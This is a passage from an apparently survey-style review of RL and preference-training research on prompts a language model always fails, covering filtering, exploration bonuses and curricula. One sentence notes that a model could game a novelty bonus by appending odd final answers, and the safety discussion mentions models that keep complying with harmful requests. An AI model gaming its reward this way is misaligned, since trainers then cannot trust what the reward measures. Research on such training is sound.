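A bigger worry is that the estimator only gets scores for questions the trainer samples. If it estimates 0.05 for a question, the trainer stops sampling answers to that question, so no new score can correct the estimate, even if the model has since improved. The estimate can still change, because the network also learns from similar questions. But if the filter removes a whole category of questions, there may be no similar questions left to learn from.

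### Selecting prompts by preference variance

In preference training, the usual aim of selection is to find prompts whose answers differ clearly in quality. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, measure this as follows. The model writes five answers to a prompt, and a separate reward model gives each answer i a reward r_i. For every pair of answers, the estimated probability that answer i is better than answer j is

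P_ij = σ(r_i − r_j)

The preference variance is the average of (P_ij − ½)² over all ordered pairs. It is 0 if the rewards are equal and approaches 0.25 when there are only two answers and one is far better. Guo and colleagues prove that the length of a prompt's DPO gradient is at most a constant times the cube root of its preference variance, when both are computed from the rewards implied by the model being trained. A second theorem extends the bound to preference variance estimated with a reward model by adding error terms. The bound means that prompts with low variance can't produce large updates, though high variance doesn't guarantee large ones.

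Their most striking experiment used UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 varied prompts with preference pairs. They call the preference labels human, although the dataset's title describes them as AI feedback. They trained one copy of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on the pairs for the 10% of prompts with the highest variance, and another on all the pairs. The main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares answers to 805 general questions with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Before this training, the model had a win rate of 24.2%. Training on a tenth of the prompts raised this to 37.0%, while the full dataset gave 36.4%, or 36.5% at its best checkpoint. Correcting for the judge's preference for long answers widened the lead, to 34.3% against 32.5%.

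So most of the dataset added nothing to this score, which is a strong argument for selection if labels are expensive. But training on low-variance prompts can still give most of the improvement. In another experiment, Guo and colleagues trained the same Llama model on pairs made from its own answers. Its length-corrected win rate rose from 24.8% to 36.2% with the highest-variance half of the UltraFeedback prompts, and to 34.8% with the lowest-variance half.

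Preference variance is also a poor guide to whether the model ever behaves acceptably. Two answers with rewards of −9 and −5 give a variance of about 0.23, the same as two answers with rewards of 5 and 9. Guo and colleagues give an example of a high-variance prompt that asks for help hacking a computer, where some answers comply and others refuse. If a model always complied in much the same way, the variance would be low and the selection method would drop the prompt.

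### Difficult prompts and difficult pairs

Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Difficult Prompts in Self-Play Preference Optimization*, sampled ten answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, ranked the prompts by average reward, and counted the lowest quarter as hard. They then trained models with DPO, pairing the best and worst of five of each model's own answers. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with the last column averaged over three random selections.

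| Model | Before training | Hardest quarter | Same number of easier prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, supervised fine-tuning only | 18.1% | 24.2% | 29.5% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.6% | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23.8% | 34.3% | 34.8% |

The first two models learned less from the hard prompts than from the easier ones, and adding the hard prompts to the rest of the data made the final model slightly worse. Removing the hardest 30% raised Tulu's score from 34.4% to 36.9%, while removing a random 30% lowered it to 33.5%. However, 30% was the best of several cut-offs that Xiao and colleagues tried on this benchmark, which inflates the result. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark, the gain over the full dataset was only 0.6 points.

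They also tried to make the hard prompts useful for training. Training from easy to hard didn't help, and neither did choosing the preferred answer from 20 samples instead of five. Taking preferred answers from a 70-billion-parameter model for the hardest 20% of prompts made almost no difference, and doing so for the hardest 40% lowered the score to 26.1%. They conclude that the limit is the model's capacity, not the quality of the preferred answers. That may be right, but the last test changed more than quality, because a much larger model's answers also differ from the model's own in style and length.

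Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, reached a similar conclusion about preference pairs. They split a dataset in half, trained a model with DPO on one half, and measured its loss on the other, averaging the losses over three different splits. A pair counts as difficult if a model trained on other pairs still tends to favour the rejected answer. Training on only the easier 50% or 60% of pairs beat training on all of them across four models of seven to nine billion parameters and two datasets. Adding the difficult UltraFeedback pairs lowered the win rate by an average of 9.4% across the four models.

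Gao and colleagues also tested whether the difficult pairs were mislabelled. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in the hardest 40% didn't prevent the drop in performance. This makes it unlikely that most of those labels were wrong, but a smaller share could have been, since swapping them all would also have spoiled the correct ones. Swapping only the labels that a reward model disagreed with raised one model's length-corrected win rate from 15.1% to 15.4%, while selecting easy pairs raised it to 27.1%. These results give little support to the claim that hard examples are mostly mislabelled, and rather more to the claim that they are too hard for the model.

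Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) recommend nearly the opposite in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*. They keep the 10% of pairs that a DPO-trained model separates least well, or gets backwards. The loss that Gao and colleagues use rises as this separation shrinks, so the two methods rank pairs by nearly the same quantity but keep opposite ends of the ranking. Qi and colleagues found that their selection beat the full dataset in more than 67.5% of comparisons. They reason that DPO gives more weight to pairs whose answers the model can't yet tell apart. But they rank the pairs with a separate model that has already had preference training, and a pair that is hard for that model may not be hard for the one being trained.

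Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, tried to settle the question by assuming a reward model that is always right. Pairs with a large difference in reward worked better than those with a small one, especially for smaller models, and the easiest 20% often matched or beat the full dataset. On balance, the evidence favours easier pairs, but "easy" here means that the two answers differ greatly in quality, not that the model usually handles the prompt well.

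None of these preference studies separates out prompts where the model never succeeds. Xiao and colleagues' hard prompts have low average rewards, but some of the answers to them may still be good. Gao and colleagues' difficult pairs include prewritten preferred answers, which the model may or may not have been able to produce itself.

### Gains on average and losses on the discarded prompts

All these studies evaluate a filter by a model's average score on general questions or mathematics problems, and that average can rise while the model still fails every prompt the filter removed. If one kind of harmful request makes up 1% of a test, a model that fails every such request loses only one point, less than Xiao and colleagues gained by removing hard prompts. Guo and colleagues also trained on a dataset partly about harmlessness, but they reported win rates, not how often the model behaved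 safely. A direct test would set aside some of the discarded prompts and compare how often models trained with and without the filter succeed on them.

Scores during training are even less informative. Zhao and colleagues found that the model's average reward rose sharply once DEPO's filter switched on, and took this as a sign that the filter was excluding intractable prompts. It probably was, but removing prompts that score 0 raises the average even if the model has learned nothing.

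Gao and colleagues' measure carries a particular risk for alignment because a pair looks difficult if it goes against what the model learned from the other pairs. In a dataset that mostly rewards helpfulness, a few pairs that prefer a refusal could easily look difficult, and the filter would then remove the examples meant to teach the model when to refuse.

Whether the trainer rechecks discarded prompts also matters. If the model succeeds on a prompt 1% of the time, sixteen answers will all be wrong about 85% of the time, so a filter that tests each prompt once, before training, would permanently delete about 85% of such prompts. Dynamic sampling would skip such a prompt just as often, but the model would learn from it on the other draws. If training on other prompts raised the success rate to 10%, dynamic sampling would use the prompt on most draws, while a one-time filter that had deleted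 it would still exclude it.

Published pipelines differ in whether and how often they remove such prompts. According to Xiong and colleagues, projects that train reasoning models commonly remove prompts that are too easy or too hard, but typically only once, before training begins. DAPO applies its rule at every step. According to Zhao and colleagues, Polaris, an open training recipe from 2025, has the current model answer the training prompts again at the start of each stage and keeps those that are challenging but solvable. The pipeline in the *LLM-jp-4* report from 2026 has no comparable rule for its safety prompts. It pairs the best answer with the worst, so a prompt with only unsafe answers can stay in the data.

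Even researchers who reject the preference for middling difficulty leave out prompts the model always fails. In *Beyond Variance*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) discarded candidates with success rates near 0 or 1 and trained a model on just two prompts, one it solved about one time in eight and one it solved about seven times in eight. This beat two prompts chosen for high variance, raising the share of AIME 2025 problems solved at least once in eight attempts from 16.8% to 22.2%. The hard prompt came from AIME 2025 itself, which makes that figure somewhat suspect.

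Defenders of filtering can reply that the discarded prompts taught the model nothing, and that the quickest way to make them useful is to improve the model on other prompts. This reply is good for GRPO, where a group of all-wrong answers has no effect through its rewards. It is weaker for preference training, where Xiao and colleagues' hard prompts improved every model they tried, though by less than easier prompts did in two of the three cases.

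The best evidence for leaving such prompts out is that a prompt's difficulty depends on the model. In the last row of Xiao and colleagues' table, the gap between hard and easier prompts is only about half a point. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen models of different sizes and found that the best share of the data to use rose from 64% for the model with three billion parameters to 81% for the one with 14 billion. A developer could therefore set hard prompts aside and bring them back for a stronger model.

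Both results, though, compare different models rather than following one model as it improves. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu are also about the same size, so earlier training probably did more than size to close the gap between them. And a prompt set aside for later becomes useful only if something else raises the model's success rate on it in the meantime. That is plausible in mathematics, where practice on one problem often helps with another. It is less certain for a model that consistently complies with some kind of harmful request, because becoming more capable doesn't by itself make it more likely to refuse.

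## The case for more exploration by the model itself

Some researchers think a model's own sampling can raise its success rate on the prompts it always fails, without a good answer from a person or a stronger model.

More exploration by the model is attractive partly because the hardest problems may have no expert who can write an answer. There is also reason to expect it to work, because a language model gives some probability to almost any text, so the missing behaviour is usually very rare rather than impossible. A trainer can penalise the failures and hope that something better replaces them, keep sampling until the model succeeds, or reward the model for trying unusual answers.

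### Learning from failed answers

Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, argue that GRPO wastes information when it ignores a group of failures, because the grader has still established that all those answers are wrong. Their method, RL-ZVP (reinforcement learning with zero-variance prompts), treats mixed groups as GRPO does. In a uniform group, it gives token t of answer i the advantage

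A_{i,t} = α · H_{i,t}, if every answer is right

A_{i,t} = −α · (max_k H_{i,k} − H_{i,t}), if every answer is wrong

H_{i,t} is the entropy of the model's choice of token at that point, so it is high where the model was unsure what to write next. The maximum is over all the tokens k in the answer, and α is a small constant. Suppose three tokens in a wrong answer have entropies of 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1, and 2.0 is the highest in the answer. With α at 0.1, their advantages are 0, −0.15 and −0.19. Le and colleagues penalize the most uncertain tokens least because the model often chooses between lines of reasoning at those points, and they want to keep those choices open.

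After training on mathematics problems, two Qwen3 models had higher average accuracy across six benchmarks with RL-ZVP than with GRPO. The average gain was 5.15 points for the eight-billion-parameter model and 2.84 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The largest gain was 8.61 points, on a set of olympiad problems, where the larger model scored 58.2% with RL-ZVP and 49.6% with GRPO. RL-ZVP also beat dynamic sampling on most benchmarks, even when dynamic sampling had three to five times as many answers.

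These gains come from all uniform groups, including those in which every answer was right as well as those in which every answer was wrong. To separate the effects of the two kinds, Le and colleagues switched off parts of the rule for the smaller model and averaged the results over three benchmarks.

| Training method | Accuracy | Problems solved at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 46.79% | 66.41% |
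| RL-ZVP, all-wrong groups only | 47.25% | 66.70% |
| RL-ZVP, all-right groups only | 47.75% | 66.26% |
| RL-ZVP, both | 49.90% | 69.77% |
| Both, with +1 and −1 in place of the entropy rule | 46.88% | 66.05% |

Le and colleagues conclude that all-wrong and all-right groups play similar roles. But the all-wrong groups alone add less than half a point of accuracy and the all-right groups about one, while together they add more than three. This combined gain is oddly large, and it depends heavily on AMC23, a set of only 40 competition problems. AMC23 accounts for 2.4 points of the 2.65-point gap between the full method and the version that learns only from all-wrong groups. The table is therefore weak evidence that the model learns much from all-wrong groups.

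The evidence from the larger model is stronger. At the start of training it solved fewer than 5% of the problems in a batch, so nearly all its uniform groups must have been failures. Over the first 200 updates, its accuracy dropped sharply with GRPO but rose smoothly with RL-ZVP. Le and colleagues attribute the difference to the signal from all-wrong groups, which is plausible, but they ran the ablation only on the smaller model. RL-ZVP is also sensitive to α. The smaller model did no better than with GRPO when α was 0.05, and it did worse when α was 0.3.

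The last row of the table shows the result of the simplest way to learn from mistakes, giving every answer in an all-wrong group an advantage of −1. Combined with an advantage of +1 for every answer in an all-right group, this gained 0.09 points. The result fits the earlier argument about baselines, since the effect of a constant penalty averages to zero on a prompt the model always fails.

Part of RL-ZVP's own rule averages out in the same way. H_{i,t} is fixed before the model samples token t, so it acts as a baseline. Only the maximum remains, and it makes answers that contain a moment of high uncertainty less likely. On a prompt the model never solves, the rule's average effect is therefore to favour answers written with steadier confidence, which does little to encourage exploration. This account is rough because it ignores the clipping of large updates and the division by answer length,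 but it fits the training records, which show the model's entropy falling during training.

AVSPO, the method in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, changes the rewards instead. When too many groups in a batch are uniform, it adds K invented rewards to each uniform group before calculating the mean and standard deviation. No answers go with these rewards, so they only shift the baseline. In an all-wrong group, the k-th invented reward is

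r_k = 0.1 · (K − k + 1) / K

and K grows with the share of uniform groups in the batch. If 56% of the groups are uniform and each has eight answers, K is 6 and the invented rewards run from 0.1 down to about 0.017. The mean of all 14 rewards is 0.025 and their standard deviation about 0.034, so each of the eight wrong answers gets an advantage of about −0.73. The choice of 0.1 hardly matters, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale.

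AVSPO thus gives all the wrong answers in a group the same penalty, much like the version that gained Le and colleagues almost nothing. Yet it beat GRPO by about 4 to 6 points on average across six Qwen2.5 models. The two studies used different models and data. AVSPO also rewards all-right groups, and the paper's results do not separate their effect from that of all-wrong groups. The training set was 500 problems chosen for their middling difficulty, so it was unlikely to include many prompts that a model always fails. Gains were also smaller on competition problems. Some of AVSPO's lead came from lowering scores less than GRPO did. On GSM8K, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 89.2% before training, 71.8% after GRPO and 77.4% after AVSPO.

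Another drawback of penalising a whole answer is that it penalises the correct steps as much as the mistakes. In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge every reasoning step in a GRPO-trained model's answers to 500 mathematics problems, without seeing whether the final answer was right. The judge model rated 51.5% of the steps in the wrong answers as correct.

Their method, EP-GRPO, tries to give each token its own direction by comparing the model with the frozen reference model:

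s_{i,t} = λ · (log π(token) − log π_ref(token))

In an all-wrong group, the method reverses the sign of s and compares each token with others at a similar stage of the reasoning. Tokens tend to lose probability if the model has come to favour them more than the reference model does, and to gain it otherwise. This gives a uniform group a training signal, but one that comes from how the model has drifted during training and contains nothing about how to solve the problem. On these prompts it mostly pulls the model back towards the reference model, which presumably failed them too. At the start of training the two models are identical, so s is zero.

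EP-GRPO raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 18.1% to 22.9% for a three-billion-parameter model, and from 27.1% to 30.3% for a seven-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's much larger reported rise, from 9.69% to 38.20% of AIME 2025 problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, is not evidence that it solved more of the problems it used to fail. The competition has 30 problems, and 38.20% of 30 is 11.46, which is not a whole number of problems. The figure is exactly what one gets by pooling all 480 answers as if they were attempts at a single problem, so it only restates the average accuracy.

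### Where the lost probability goes

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, derived what an update does to answers the trainer did not sample. They treat each complete answer b as one option with a raw score, which the model converts into a probability π_b. An update changes the score by

Δ_b = η · (A_b − C · π_b)

where η is the step size, A_b is the advantage of b (zero if b was not sampled), and C is the sum of the advantages in the group. In GRPO the advantages sum to zero, so unsampled answers keep their scores. If every sampled answer gets a penalty, C is negative and each unsampled answer gains in proportion to the probability it already had.

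Suppose that a model gives one wrong answer with probability 0.7, a second wrong answer with probability 0.2999, and the right answer with probability 0.0001. All eight samples are the first wrong answer, and each gets an advantage of −1, so C is −8. The second wrong answer's score rises by about 2.4η and the right answer's by 0.0008η, which is 3,000 times less. Almost all the probability that the first wrong answer loses goes to the second wrong answer.

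If the trainer keeps going, the second wrong answer will come up and lose probability too. The penalty slowly eliminates wrong answers this way, which can work when a prompt has only a handful of likely ones. When there are thousands of ways to fail, the penalty must first lower the probability of every wrong answer that is more likely than the right one. In a real network, it also lowers it for right answers that resemble the wrong ones.

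Yu, Chen and colleagues also tested giving failures more weight. In groups with both right and wrong answers, they cut the advantage of right answers to a tenth and left the penalties for wrong ones unchanged. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model trained this way solved more problems than GRPO on all three benchmarks, particularly when it had many attempts, and its answers became more varied. Later in training, though, the number of problems it failed on every attempt suddenly increased. Emphasising failures is meant to reduce such cases but can apparently also cause them. The researchers think confident wrong answers had displaced right ones.

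The paper's method, A-GRAE, weakens the advantage of right answers while the model is doing badly and restores it as the model improves. It also shifts weight from easier problems to harder ones. The untrained model and the GRPO-trained model each solved 14 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems at least once in 256 attempts, and the A-GRAE-trained model solved 17. So at least three of those 17 are problems that the untrained model failed in all 256 attempts.

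This is some of the clearest evidence that training can teach a model to solve problems it has always failed. A-GRAE leaves the advantages of all-wrong groups at zero, so the improvement must have spread from other problems. But there were only three such problems, and the model may already have been able to solve them occasionally. A model that solves a problem 0.3% of the time has a 46% chance of failing all 256 attempts.

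### Drawing more samples

The most direct response to a uniform failure is to keep sampling. The chance that n answers all fail is (1−p)^n, so a 95% chance of at least one success requires

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1−p)

| Success rate p | Answers needed for a 95% chance of a success | Groups of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 38 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 375 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 3,745 |

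The answers can be spread across several groups. If the success rate stays at 1%, sampling eight answers on each of 38 passes over the prompt gives the same chance of a success as sampling about 300 at once. At 0.01%, no ordinary training run repeats a prompt often enough to make a success likely.

Small increases in group size help little at such rates. Going from eight answers to ten raises the chance of at least one success from 7.7% to 9.6% when p is 0.01. Yu, Li and colleagues tested that change as a comparison for EP-GRPO, and average accuracy rose from 18.1% to 19.1%. On AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, accuracy fell from 4.6% to 2.9%. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, brought the average to 18.9%.

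Having fewer uniform groups doesn't guarantee a better model either. The AVSPO paper varied the group size from two to eight. The share of uniform groups early in training fell from 52% with groups of two to 15% with groups of eight, but accuracy was nearly the same with groups of three (58.7%) and groups of eight (59.0%).

Sampling can also be adaptive, so that a prompt gets more answers only while it keeps failing. In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) mention one method that sets the number of answers by the difficulty of the question. If a prompt's success rate is p, a trainer who stops at the first success needs 1/p answers on average, which is 100 at a rate of 1% and 10,000 at 0.01%. Adaptive sampling can shift answers from easy prompts to hard ones, but it can't reduce the average number needed at a given success rate.

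The extra answers also have to be for the prompt that failed. DAPO's dynamic sampling replaces a failed prompt with another one, so its additional computing doesn't help the model solve the failed prompt. In an experiment by Hu and colleagues, DAPO generated about three batches of answers for every one it used. The trained model solved 63.6% of test problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 66.4% for GRPO, which used a third as many prompts.

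The table assumes that p stays constant, but training may lower it. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, counted how many training questions a model had solved at least once during a GRPO run, and how many the untrained model solved when sampled the same number of times. GRPO was ahead at first but ended up solving fewer questions than the untrained model.

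Song and colleagues found that as the model settled on its answers to the solved questions, it also tried fewer distinct answers on the unsolved ones. This is surprising because unsolved questions give GRPO no signal to change the model's answers to them. A trainer looking for rare successes might therefore do better to look early in training, or to keep sampling the original model.

### Bonuses for new answers

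An exploration bonus gives the model extra reward for an answer that is new or unusual. The oldest kind is count-based. The learner records how often it has tried each option and gets more for the ones it has tried least. Counting whole answers is no use with a language model, since almost every long answer is unique. Song and colleagues count final answers instead. Even with a large number of samples, the untrained models gave fewer than 50 distinct final answers to a mathematics question on average. Their bonus for giving final answer a to question x is

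b(x, a) = min(1, √(1 / N(x, a)))

where N(x, a) is the number of times the model has given that answer so far. A new answer earns 1, and one the model has given 100 times earns 0.1. The trainer multiplies the bonus by a constant and adds it to the GRPO advantage, so eight wrong answers no longer all count the same. The model could collect the bonus by writing an odd number after its usual reasoning. To prevent this, the update applies only to the reasoning and skips the final answer itself.

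With this bonus, the models solved more of the training questions, but their accuracy on test questions didn't consistently improve. Song and colleagues suspect that the bonus keeps sending the model back to answers it has already found to be wrong, so they tried subtracting a constant from the bonus. If the constant is 0.5, an answer earns a positive bonus the first three times the model gives it, nothing the fourth time, and a penalty after that. Models trained this way solved slightly fewer training questions than those trained with the plain bonus, but still more than those trained with GRPO, and they consistently did better than the GRPO models on test questions.

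Another version penalises an answer for matching others in the same group. On unsolved questions, it raised the average number of distinct answers in a group of eight from 4.8 to 5.4, but it solved fewer training questions than the version with the constant. Apparently, a model can vary its answers within each group and still repeat the same wrong answers from one group to the next.

The count of training questions solved is the most relevant of these measures to uniform failure, because the model had failed every earlier attempt at each newly solved question. However, the count includes many questions that just needed a few more tries. Song and colleagues also assembled a harder set of questions that the untrained model had failed 512 times in a row, but their main comparisons use an easy and a medium set.

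They also proved that having few possible answers is not enough to make the search easy. In a simplified setting with K lines of reasoning and only m final answers, any algorithm can in the worst case lose as much reward as if it had to try all K lines one by one. This happens when learning about one line of reasoning has no effect on others that lead to the same answer. If the learning does carry over, the loss over T attempts grows only as √(m · T · log T). Counting final answers therefore helps only to the extent that the model generalises between lines of reasoning that share an answer.

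### Novelty in the model's internal representation

Many tasks have no short final answer to count. Tuyls and colleagues measure novelty from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They average these over an answer to get a vector h, and compare it with the vectors of earlier answers:

bonus(h) = hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, where Σ = λI + the sum of h_j h_jᵀ over the earlier answers j

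The matrix Σ records which directions the earlier answers have covered, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. The bonus is large when h points in a direction that few of those answers share. In reinforcement learning, Σ covers all the answers in the current group, including the one being scored. Suppose λ is 1 and a group has eight answers, each with a vector of length 1. Seven of the vectors are identical, and the eighth is at right angles to them. Each of the seven answers gets a bonus of 1/8, and the eighth gets 1/2.

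The first test of the measure involved no training. A model generated a large pool of answers, and the method picked a varied subset for a checker to grade. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, this more than halved the number of answers that had to be checked to find a correct one on four tasks. The benefit was greatest on the hardest questions. On the hardest problems in Game of 24, a number puzzle, one model needed only a third as many checks.

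This saves checking but not generation, because the right answer must already be in the pool. A second version changes the model's probabilities while the model writes, so it can produce answers that ordinary sampling would miss. On 200 of the hardest solvable questions in a mathematics benchmark, this version solved fewer than ordinary sampling when given few attempts, and it solved more only after roughly 500 to 650 attempts. The test deliberately excluded questions thought to be unsolvable.

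Tuyls and colleagues found two cases where the measure failed. The weakest models gained nothing from it or did worse, presumably because their internal representations are poorer. It also didn't help when the pool came from high-temperature sampling. The researchers suspect that such answers are often incoherent, and incoherent text looks novel without being any more likely to be right.

They then added the bonus to GRPO's rewards and trained a seven-billion-parameter model. On AIME 2024, it solved as many problems in 80 attempts as a model trained with GRPO alone did in 256. With many attempts, the GRPO-only model solved fewer problems than the original model, and the bonus prevented that loss. Part of the gain therefore comes from keeping solutions that GRPO alone would have lost. But the new model's answers were also less probable under the original model than the GRPO-only model's were,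 which suggests that it had moved beyond the original model's most probable answers.

### Bonuses only for correct answers

Both bonuses can reward a wrong answer for being different. ExTra, by Hu and colleagues, prevents this by giving a bonus only to correct answers. The bonus is larger the less an answer resembles other recent answers to the same prompt, as judged by a small separate network that compares meanings. This is safer, but a group with no correct answer gets no bonus.

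ExTra has a separate mechanism for those groups. It cuts the failed answers into partial solutions, scores each by the model's average entropy when writing it, and smooths the scores across similar partial solutions. It then picks the one with the lowest score. In a later batch, the model gets the problem again with that partial solution as the start of its answer, and training applies only to what it writes next.

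Hu and colleagues justify this with an identity. If q is the chance of success from a given opening, then p is the average of q over all the openings the model might write. Some openings must therefore be at least as good as starting afresh, and any that are better will yield successes sooner. The identity also implies that if p is exactly zero, q is zero for every opening the model can write, so restarting from one can't help.

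Choosing a good opening is also hard. Across 600 openings from 22 problems, entropy had a correlation of −0.229 with the success rate of the continuations. This is weak, though better than 20 other measures. The model sometimes solved each of the 22 problems, so the test doesn't show that low entropy picks out a good opening on a problem the model always fails. If the model is confidently wrong, low entropy would be a poor guide.

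Trained separately, the two parts of ExTra gave quite different results on six benchmarks with a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

| Addition to GRPO | Change in accuracy | Change in problems solved at least once in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting from partial solutions | +0.9 points | −1.2 points |
| Bonus for novel correct answers | +4.0 points | +4.2 points |
| Both | +4.9 points | +6.8 points |

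The restarts are meant to help with prompts where all of the model's answers fail. On their own, they improved accuracy little and slightly narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. They helped more when combined with the bonus, perhaps because a more varied model produces better openings to choose from. Still, most of the improvement came from the bonus, which applies only where the model has already succeeded.

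Accuracy depends heavily on the size of the bonus. At five times the default strength, it fell to 41.6%, well below the 48.0% that the model reached with restarts and no bonus. The method also adds more than five minutes to each training step, and the comparison with DAPO leaves out this time because it counts only prompts.

### When novelty can reach the missing behaviour

A bonus, like any other reward, applies only to answers the model has already given. It can lead to an answer the model has never given only if the unusual failures it rewards bring the model closer to that answer. This is often plausible in mathematics. A new wrong number may come from a new method, and a new method with one error is closer to a solution than the old mistake was. If a question has only 50 or so likely final answers, and the model can be made to try them about equally often, around 150 attempts give a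 95% chance of producing the right one.

Exploration is much less promising when failures can vary without limit. A model that always complies with a harmful request could do so as a list, a story, a poem or a computer program. Each of these would be new, but none would be closer to a refusal. Chen and colleagues saw something like this in safety training, where unsafe answers grew more varied while remaining unsafe. A bonus that ignored safety would reward that variety. A bonus only for safe answers would not, but a group of eight unsafe answers would then earn nothing, leaving the original problem unsolved.

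Counting outcomes doesn't solve this problem. If the only outcomes are "safe" and "unsafe", all eight unsafe answers have the same count and earn the same bonus. Finer categories, such as complying, complying with a warning, asking about the purpose and declining, would allow the bonus to differ between answers. But whoever draws up such a list must already know what the missing behaviour looks like, and could probably write an example of it.

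The measure of novelty also has to capture differences in meaning. Hu and colleagues compared their meaning-based bonus with one that rewards unusual four-word sequences. Accuracy was nearly the same, but the model solved 73.2% of problems at least once in 16 attempts with the meaning-based bonus, compared with 68.2% with the other. Rewarding new wording apparently produces many paraphrases.

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) compares several exploration bonuses for preference training, using a reward model to judge answers to general prompts. It measures average rewards and win rates, so a bonus could score well without improving the answers to prompts the model always fails. A reward model can also misjudge unusual answers because it was trained on few like them, and a bonus pushes the model being trained towards those answers. Tuyls and colleagues list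 this risk of exploring without a reliable checker among the open problems, and Le and colleagues say the same of extending RL-ZVP to safety training.

A reliable checker isn't always enough. On the graph-search puzzle described earlier, a program can check every path, but incentives for diversity still failed to produce a first success.

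## The case for easier problems first

Easier versions of the graph-search puzzle did lead to a first success on the hard one. Training that builds up to hard problems through easier ones is called curriculum learning. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) treats it as an indirect form of exploration, because it changes which problems the model practises on rather than how it searches for answers.

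### How practice on a short task can help with a long one

Suppose a task takes ten steps, all needing the same skill, and the model gets each step right with probability s, independently of the others. Its success rate is then s^10 on the whole task and s^2 on a two-step version.

| Chance of getting a step right | Success rate with two steps | Success rate with ten steps | Mixed groups of eight with ten steps |
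|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 0.0006% | 0.005% |
| 0.6 | 36% | 0.6% | 4.7% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 35% | 97% |

When s is 0.3, a trainer would need about 21,000 groups of the ten-step task to see one success. But about half of the groups for the two-step version are mixed, so GRPO can train on them. If this training raises s to 0.9, the model will solve the ten-step task about a third of the time, despite never having earned a reward on it.

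This only works if the steps share a skill. If one of the ten steps needs something the model never does, the model's chance of getting all ten right stays at zero, however much it improves on the other nine.

Some evidence suggests that skills learned separately can combine. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. Each training problem covered one of six features, such as gravity or a rotating container. Before training, the model almost never solved problems that combined two features. Afterwards, it solved 60–70% of the problems in several combinations it had not practised. It still failed almost every problem that needed a new kind of solution, such as finding the special conditions under which the motion repeats exactly.

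### The graph-search experiment

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested what helps a model that never succeeds. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the star-shaped graph with ten arms of ten nodes. The reward was 1 for the right path and 0 for anything else, and the model's success rate started at zero. A variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation failed, as one would expect, and so did three methods meant for sparse rewards.

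VinePPO tries to assign credit to each step of reasoning. It estimates the chance of success before and after a step by finishing the answer several times from each point, then rewards the step by the difference. When every attempt fails, both estimates are zero, so the step gets no reward.

Progress rewards make the same comparison, but a second model finishes the answers, so a step can earn credit even if the model in training always fails. Prakash and Buvanesh tried two helper models that could solve about 65% and 85% of the hard puzzles. The rewards were non-zero on roughly half of the steps or a little more. The model in training still never solved the puzzles, and its answers often collapsed into repeated words or characters. The researchers suspect that the helpers worked too differently from that model for the rewards to be useful.

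The diversity method trains a model to get at least one of several answers right. When the model is almost certain to fail, the method's penalties for wrong answers become very large, and these also made the model repeat itself. A stronger penalty for drifting from the reference model prevented the repetition, but the success rate stayed at zero.

All of these methods solved a puzzle with three arms of three nodes, which the model got right about 20% of the time before training. They could evidently make occasional successes more frequent but could not produce the first one.

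Then Prakash and Buvanesh replaced half of the training data with easy puzzles that had five arms of five nodes. With the same training method, the model learned to solve about 85% of the hard puzzles. A model trained only on the easy puzzles solved about 65% of the hard ones, so most of the improvement came from learning on the easy puzzles, and the rest came from including hard ones in training.

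Two other kinds of easy puzzle did not help. When the easy puzzles had two arms of five nodes, the model often explored two arms and then committed to an answer, which is no use on the hard puzzles, which have ten arms. When the easy puzzles had five arms of two nodes, the model looked up the connection in the list and showed no sign of learning to back out of a wrong arm. In both cases the average reward levelled off at about 0.5, the reward for solving all the easy puzzles and none of the hard ones.

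Mixing all three kinds of easy puzzle with the hard one worked, so Prakash and Buvanesh advise trainers to add every easier version they have. This seems sensible, but the experiment doesn't show that a large enough collection of easy problems will contain a helpful one, because their mixture included the five-by-five puzzles, which they already knew to work. It does show that the unhelpful puzzles did no harm in that mixture. They also tested only this puzzle and this model.

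### Similar difficulty is not enough

Sun and colleagues found that the type of easy problem also mattered in a different task. They adapted *Manufactoria*, an old computer game in which players build machines that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry, into a small programming language that no model could have seen before. Their target was a family of puzzles about detecting a given colour sequence. The four-billion-parameter Qwen model failed these puzzles even with 128 attempts at each.

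One curriculum moved from basic puzzles to ones about matching patterns of colours, and then to the target, which the model mastered almost completely. When a second curriculum replaced the pattern puzzles with equally difficult ones that treat the colours as digits and compare numbers, the model's success rate stayed low. The target involves detecting sequences, which requires much the same skills as matching patterns but different ones from comparing numbers.

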